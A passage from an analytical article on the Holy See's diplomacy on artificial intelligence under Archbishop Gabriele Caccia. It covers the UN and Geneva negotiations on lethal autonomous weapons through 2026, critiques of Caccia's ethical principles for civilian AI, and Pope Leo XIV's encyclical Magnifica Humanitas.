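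At the November 2026 review conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, JURIST reports. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent the armed services a new AI strategy and told them that "we must more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy", according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). A voluntary norm would leave the United States free to change course if a rival moved ahead, which a treaty would make much harder.

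Supporters of a treaty answer that governments wrote the existing laws of war for decisions made by people, not for automated targeting. An army can accept every duty in the Geneva Conventions and still not know how much supervision a drone needs, and its enemy may have reached a different conclusion. The supporters have the stronger argument, because if existing law settled the matter, Russia would lose very little by accepting a treaty that spelled it out. Caccia's claim that these weapons already transgress every legal boundary did not help their case, since a government that opposes new rules could agree with it and conclude that none are needed.

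On where to negotiate, Belgium argued in October 2025 that the Geneva talks were mature enough for states to settle their remaining differences in negotiations. Algeria said the world could not delay an instrument any longer. Russia again called the Geneva group the optimal platform. All three statements are in the machine transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025).

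### Geneva in 2026

The expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that describes what counts as LAWS, which AFP called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text is not binding, so states still lack a legal definition. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

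Guterres and Spoljaric were already asking for less than they had three years earlier, when they wanted negotiations to be finished by 2026. In an August statement quoted in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), they called the coming review conference the clearest path for states "to decide to move to negotiate" a treaty. On 30 October, Leo XIV also appealed to the states that would meet in Geneva to move towards a ban.

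Early in the conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold describes how the proposal was then weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message that week.

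The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Thöni has a point, because the group can now write provisions as well as discuss them. But Russia, which had argued for years in New York that this work belonged in Geneva, would not agree to negotiate there. Its objection to new rules now looks much more important than its objection to holding the talks in New York.

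As of December 2026, states have missed the deadline for a treaty and have not begun, or even agreed, to negotiate one. Meanwhile, according to Deen, armies are using autonomous weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and several African civil wars.

The Holy See submitted a position paper to the November conference, as Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports. Caccia had been in Washington for months, and the paper is not his. In it, the Holy See asks for a moratorium, a binding treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). Caccia's delegation had made a similar proposal in New York in 2022, before it adopted the Secretary-General's wording.

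### Reception and influence

Catholic publications covered Caccia's speeches. Catholic Review in the United States reported his May 2025 speech, as did the Sunday Examiner, a Hong Kong weekly, in *Holy See calls for respect for human dignity, international law*. General news outlets covered other Vatican officials and the pope. Fox News reported Balestrero's August 2024 speech in Geneva, The Star covered Gallagher, and Newsweek wrote about Leo's appeal. A pope attracts more coverage than an ambassador to the UN, and a paragraph on LAWS in the middle of a speech on disarmament gives a reporter little to report.

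In its First Committee speech, Stop Killer Robots (2024) listed "faith leaders" with technology experts and Nobel laureates among those who backed a treaty by 2026. The coalition thanked the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria for hosting conferences. When Belgium argued for an instrument in October 2025, it cited Guterres, Spoljaric and the Pact for the Future, which world leaders had adopted in 2024.

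The official texts show no role for the Holy See. In L.41 the sponsors thank UN bodies, regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, academia, industry and "other stakeholders". The draft is dated 14 October 2025, three days before Caccia addressed the committee, and the committee voted on it under the same number three weeks later. He may have lobbied the sponsors earlier, as private conversations rarely leave a public record, but the draft does not include a ban by 2026.

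The public record of the votes and the Geneva talks does not show that Caccia changed any state's position. It contains no changed vote and no diplomat who credited him with a change of policy. Several of the sponsors, such as Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, Ireland and Malta, have large Catholic populations, which may suggest the Holy See's influence, but the sponsors also include Cuba, Kazakhstan, Sri Lanka and New Zealand. The Holy See was also repeating a deadline that Guterres had set and that many governments already supported. Russia and the United States, whose agreement mattered most, still opposed a binding treaty at the end of 2026.

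## Human dignity, inequality and the rules for civilian AI

The Holy See wanted to ban autonomous weapons, but it welcomed AI in hospitals, schools and offices and asked for rules on its use. Caccia made this case most fully in a short speech on 7 May 2025 to the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation for sustainable development. He spoke about the "standardized use of AI", meaning AI as the default way of solving problems.

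He said AI could give far more people access to knowledge, but he raised two objections to relying on it alone.

The first was about social ties. Caccia warned that people who systematically take their problems to AI may lose the habit of "solidarity, mutual help and debate" and become isolated. A farmer with a diseased crop might ask a chatbot instead of her neighbour. She may well get a better answer, but the neighbour would have remembered the favour and come to her for help the next year. Caccia offered no evidence that this happens on a large scale, and AI could also strengthen social ties, since people who solve problems faster have more time for each other.

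Caccia's second objection was that basic services run mainly or only on AI may favour people who can already pay for advanced, personalised tools, while others struggle to get any access at all. In health care, he said, AI could reinforce a "medicine for the rich". This is plausible where the tools are expensive or need a good internet connection. But a government could also give poor districts a cheap chatbot while richer patients keep their human doctors. Caccia's first objection fits that case better, because poor patients would have access to the technology but not to a human doctor.

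He concluded that the benefits of AI should reach everyone and that governments, then designing new UN bodies for AI, needed "common ethical guardrails".

In his speech to diplomats, Caccia quoted *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture had issued less than four months earlier, in January 2025. All three of the speech's footnotes cite it. *Antiqua et Nova* is meant especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also for a wider audience (Holy See Press Office, 2025).

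Caccia used the note's definition of the technocratic paradigm, Pope Francis's term for the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. In April 2024 the Holy See's delegation had described another side of it, the assumption that all technological progress is good in itself, and answered with Francis's remark that "[n]ot every increase in power represents progress for humanity". Few people would admit to either belief, so the term is more useful for describing a habit, such as a health ministry buying software before asking whether it needs more nurses.

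### Dignity and the last hospital bed

In the passage that Caccia quoted, the Vatican departments warned that this way of thinking often sets human dignity aside for the sake of efficiency. The Church uses "dignity" to mean the worth that God gives every human being. In everyday speech, the word can also mean composure or independence, which people may lose when they fall ill. The worth that the Church describes does not depend on intelligence or usefulness, and people keep it even if they are disabled, fall ill or commit crimes. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, called this dignity "infinite" in May 2026, according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

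Caccia applied this idea to technology. At a UN side event in February 2024, the Holy See (2024) proposed making dignity "the key criterion in evaluating emerging technologies". Net One, which co-hosted the event, keeps the speech in a file under his name.

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. Software estimates that one has a 70 per cent chance of surviving with treatment and the other, a woman with Down's syndrome, a 55 per cent chance. Under the test, the hospital clearly may not put her second because it considers her life worth less, or because she will never earn much. It also may not treat the estimate as a measure of her value, which, the delegation said in April 2024, again quoting Francis, "cannot be measured by data alone".

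Her score might also be too low because doctors used to treat patients like her less aggressively, so more of them died, and the software learned from those deaths. This can happen even if nobody who uses the software now thinks less of her. Her dignity gives the hospital a strong reason to look for such errors, but finding them takes statistics.

Now suppose both estimates are right. The hospital could give the bed to the patient more likely to survive, to whoever arrived first, or to the winner of a lottery. Defenders of each rule can say it treats the patients as equals. Dignity rules out certain reasons for choosing between the patients, but it does not determine who should get the bed.

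In his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching, Pope Leo XIV has since forbidden people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, according to Catholic World Report's *Apostolic nuncio calls for ‘moral voice’ in AI development* (2026). Refusing someone the last bed is often irreversible, so under this rule the software could advise but a doctor would have to decide. The rule does not cover what to do if a tired doctor accepts every recommendation.

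Taken literally, it also forbids too much. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, and a patient whose device waited for a doctor's approval would probably die. Most people would say, sensibly, that the patient and the doctor made the decision when they chose the implant, but military writers make much the same argument about commanders who deploy autonomous weapons. Anyone who accepts the implant and rejects the weapon needs a further reason, such as the patient's consent.

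### The Rome Call and the charge of vagueness

Caccia drew more specific principles from the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, signed it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. At a meeting of the UN's Economic and Social Council on 6 May 2025, the Holy See Mission (2025) listed six of the Call's principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability and privacy. The text does not name the speaker, but the May newsletter of the Holy See Mission (2025) identifies him as Caccia.

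The next day he mentioned only four principles and replaced "responsibility" with "accountability". The words overlap in meaning, but a company can take its responsibilities seriously without having to answer to anyone outside it.

The Rome Call's promoters also use the word "algorethics", meaning ethics for algorithms. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, used it in the General Assembly in September 2023, according to the Rome Call's *Algorethics at the UN* (2023). Caccia did not use it in any of the three speeches where he cited the Rome Call.

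An obvious objection is that such principles are too general to guide a regulator. Suppose a government agency uses software to assess claims for disability benefits. It could call itself transparent if it told applicants about the software, explained each refusal, or published the code. The regulator has to choose among these measures, which differ greatly in cost and in what an applicant learns.

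Impartiality is harder still. If valid claims are more common in one group than in another, software whose scores are equally reliable for both will usually still make more mistakes of one kind in one group, such as refusing valid claims. The agency therefore cannot be impartial in every sense, and the word alone does not specify which sense should take priority. A company could also sign up to all six principles without changing anything, and Caccia did not say how anyone would check compliance.

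His defence, on 6 May, was that the Rome Call had brought governments, international organisations and companies together on an ethical basis for future regulation, which would help lawmakers balance regulation and innovation. Anna Rowlands, a scholar of Catholic social thought at Durham University, answered a similar criticism of *Magnifica Humanitas* in September 2026. "The task of the church is not to offer solutions," she said, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Catholic church provides needed moral compass* (2026). She expected people to find solutions by reasoning together about the questions the encyclical raises. Many constitutions similarly promise equality in a single sentence and leave the courts to work out what it requires.

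This defence works well for an encyclical, which a pope writes for the whole Church and for decades of use, but less well for a speech to diplomats who are designing institutions and will have to agree on wording. The Holy See can be exact, as it showed in 2016 with its tests for human control of weapons. On civilian AI, it came closest to this on 23 September 2024, when the Holy See Mission (2024) in New York called for a framework covering the whole life cycle of AI, including data protection, accountability, bias and the effect on jobs. A law could be organised around these topics, but the delegation did not suggest what it should say about them.

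### The nuclear comparison

In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Francis urged countries to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI. The Holy See's delegation repeated this call on 1 April 2024 in the Disarmament Commission, where UN member states discuss disarmament and make recommendations. The published text does not include the speaker's name, but Zengarini identifies him as Caccia in *Holy See*, an article for Vatican News.

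Zengarini also reports that he wanted the AI treaty to be modelled on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans those weapons outright. The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (2024) does not support this. The delegation praised the nuclear ban in an earlier passage about nuclear weapons, but it compared its AI proposals to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency.

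Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons but may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert material to bombs. A similar AI treaty would allow civilian uses and control dangerous ones. The delegation evidently had this in mind, because it credited the non-proliferation system with letting humanity "benefit from the peaceful use of nuclear technology".

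It also pointed out that governments created the atomic agency before the treaty, and repeated the proposal from its 2021 Geneva working paper that states consider an international agency for AI. Creating an agency first has practical advantages, since it can hire experts and start gathering information while governments are still arguing about the law.

But the analogy has weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to produce, whereas anyone with access to a trained AI model can copy it like any other file. AI inspectors would probably have to monitor large data centres and advanced chips instead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, although they promise to negotiate disarmament. An AI treaty on that pattern might protect the lead that a few countries and companies already have, which would conflict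 with the delegation's wish for technology to serve "humanity as a whole, rather than particular interests".

A year later Caccia addressed the same commission, and this time his name is on the text. The UN's copy is dated 7 April 2025, while *Holy See warns global nuclear disarmament, AI regulation 'imperative' at UN* (Christian, 2025) gives 8 April. He said that the growing use of AI in weapons "could pose further existential risks". He cited the section of Francis's message that calls for a treaty, but he himself asked for "a legal framework" and "binding instruments" and did not mention an agency.

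In both years the delegation acknowledged that such an agreement, its most ambitious proposal for civilian AI, was beyond the commission's remit. At the two meetings on civilian AI in May 2025, Caccia spoke of regulation and guardrails but did not ask for a treaty.

### The Global Digital Compact and the new UN bodies

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology rather than a treaty, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it, they agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue, where governments and others would discuss how to govern AI. Neither can make binding rules.

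On 23 September 2024, the Holy See took note of the Pact and its annexes in a text that names no speaker. It expressed reservations about "sexual and reproductive health", "reproductive rights" and "gender", but none about AI. In *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*, delivered in Geneva a month later, Balestrero (2024) counted the compact's adoption among the creative responses to digital change.

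In May 2025, while governments were still working out the details of the panel and the Dialogue, Caccia asked them to base both on common ethical principles. He had left New York by the time the two bodies presented their first work. The Holy See Mission (2026) welcomed the panel on 19 June 2026, at a meeting with its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Mission said that careful assessment of AI's risks and opportunities was "an act of responsibility" and no obstacle to progress.

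Balestrero spoke for the Holy See at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva that July. *Holy See* (de Carvalho, 2026) reports that he asked for human oversight of every critical choice an automated system makes. He reasoned that only persons can be full moral causes of what happens, which is close to the Holy See's premise about weapons. He also warned that concentrating technology in a few powerful companies could make its harms much worse, a point Caccia had not made in his May 2025 speeches.

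Caccia's delegation left few recorded statements on the digital divide, the gap between people with good access to digital technology and people without it. In December 2025, at a UN review of progress towards an information society, the Holy See Mission (2025) asked for investment, money and technology to help developing countries close such gaps. This request made Caccia's earlier worry about services that favour the rich somewhat more concrete, though the text does not name the speaker.

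The delegation said even less about AI and employment, almost nothing beyond the clause about jobs in the September 2024 speech. This is surprising, because modern Catholic social teaching began with an encyclical about industrial workers, Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* of 1891.

### Leo XIV and *Magnifica Humanitas*

The cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025, the day after Caccia's speech to the science forum. By December the delegation was quoting two passages from texts Leo had issued in the previous seven weeks, though its policy did not change. In one passage, Leo worried about what AI might do to people's "openness to truth and beauty", a less material concern than access to health care. The other was about dignity and the common good, in terms Francis might have used.

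Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Caccia had already moved to Washington, so he never cited it as the Holy See's observer at the UN. According to Omnes, Leo calls in the encyclical for regulation to protect justice and limit the distorting effects of technological power, but says regulation is only part of the answer.

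Leo also says that people must examine how a system's makers designed it and what view of the human person its data and models contain, as well as whether it is used for good or bad purposes. This standard is more demanding than Caccia's, who spoke on 7 May 2025 of "the way AI is used". In the case of the hospital with one bed, doctors would have to use the system carefully, and someone would also have to ask why the developers chose to predict survival and whose records they used.

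As nuncio, Caccia has presented the encyclical to American audiences. On 3 June 2026 he told more than 400 officials, executives and academics at a Washington gala that dignity must guide AI "from the beginning, at every stage", according to Decode39's *The Algorithm and Humanism*. That phrase covers the design of AI as well as its use. He also compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which brought him closer to the subject of work than he had come in his main UN speeches on AI.

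At Georgetown University on 9 September, Caccia explained what he meant by a moral voice: "Not everything which is possible to be done should be done." If a machine makes life-and-death decisions, he asked, "who is accountable?" His delegation had raised this concern at the UN about autonomous weapons, and he now extended it to AI in general.

On 15 October, Caccia spoke in Salt Lake City at the opening of the G20 Interfaith Forum, a religious gathering held alongside the meetings of the G20 group of large economies. The G20's leaders were due to discuss growth, energy and AI in Miami that December. OSV News' *Global progress must ‘truly serve the human person’* (2026) reports that Caccia connected these subjects through the question of whether progress would "truly serve the human person". He said that innovation alone does not tell people what is good. According to Kathpress' *USA*, he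 acknowledged that religious communities do not have a technical solution to every economic or technological problem, but said that they keep alive the questions of meaning and moral responsibility.
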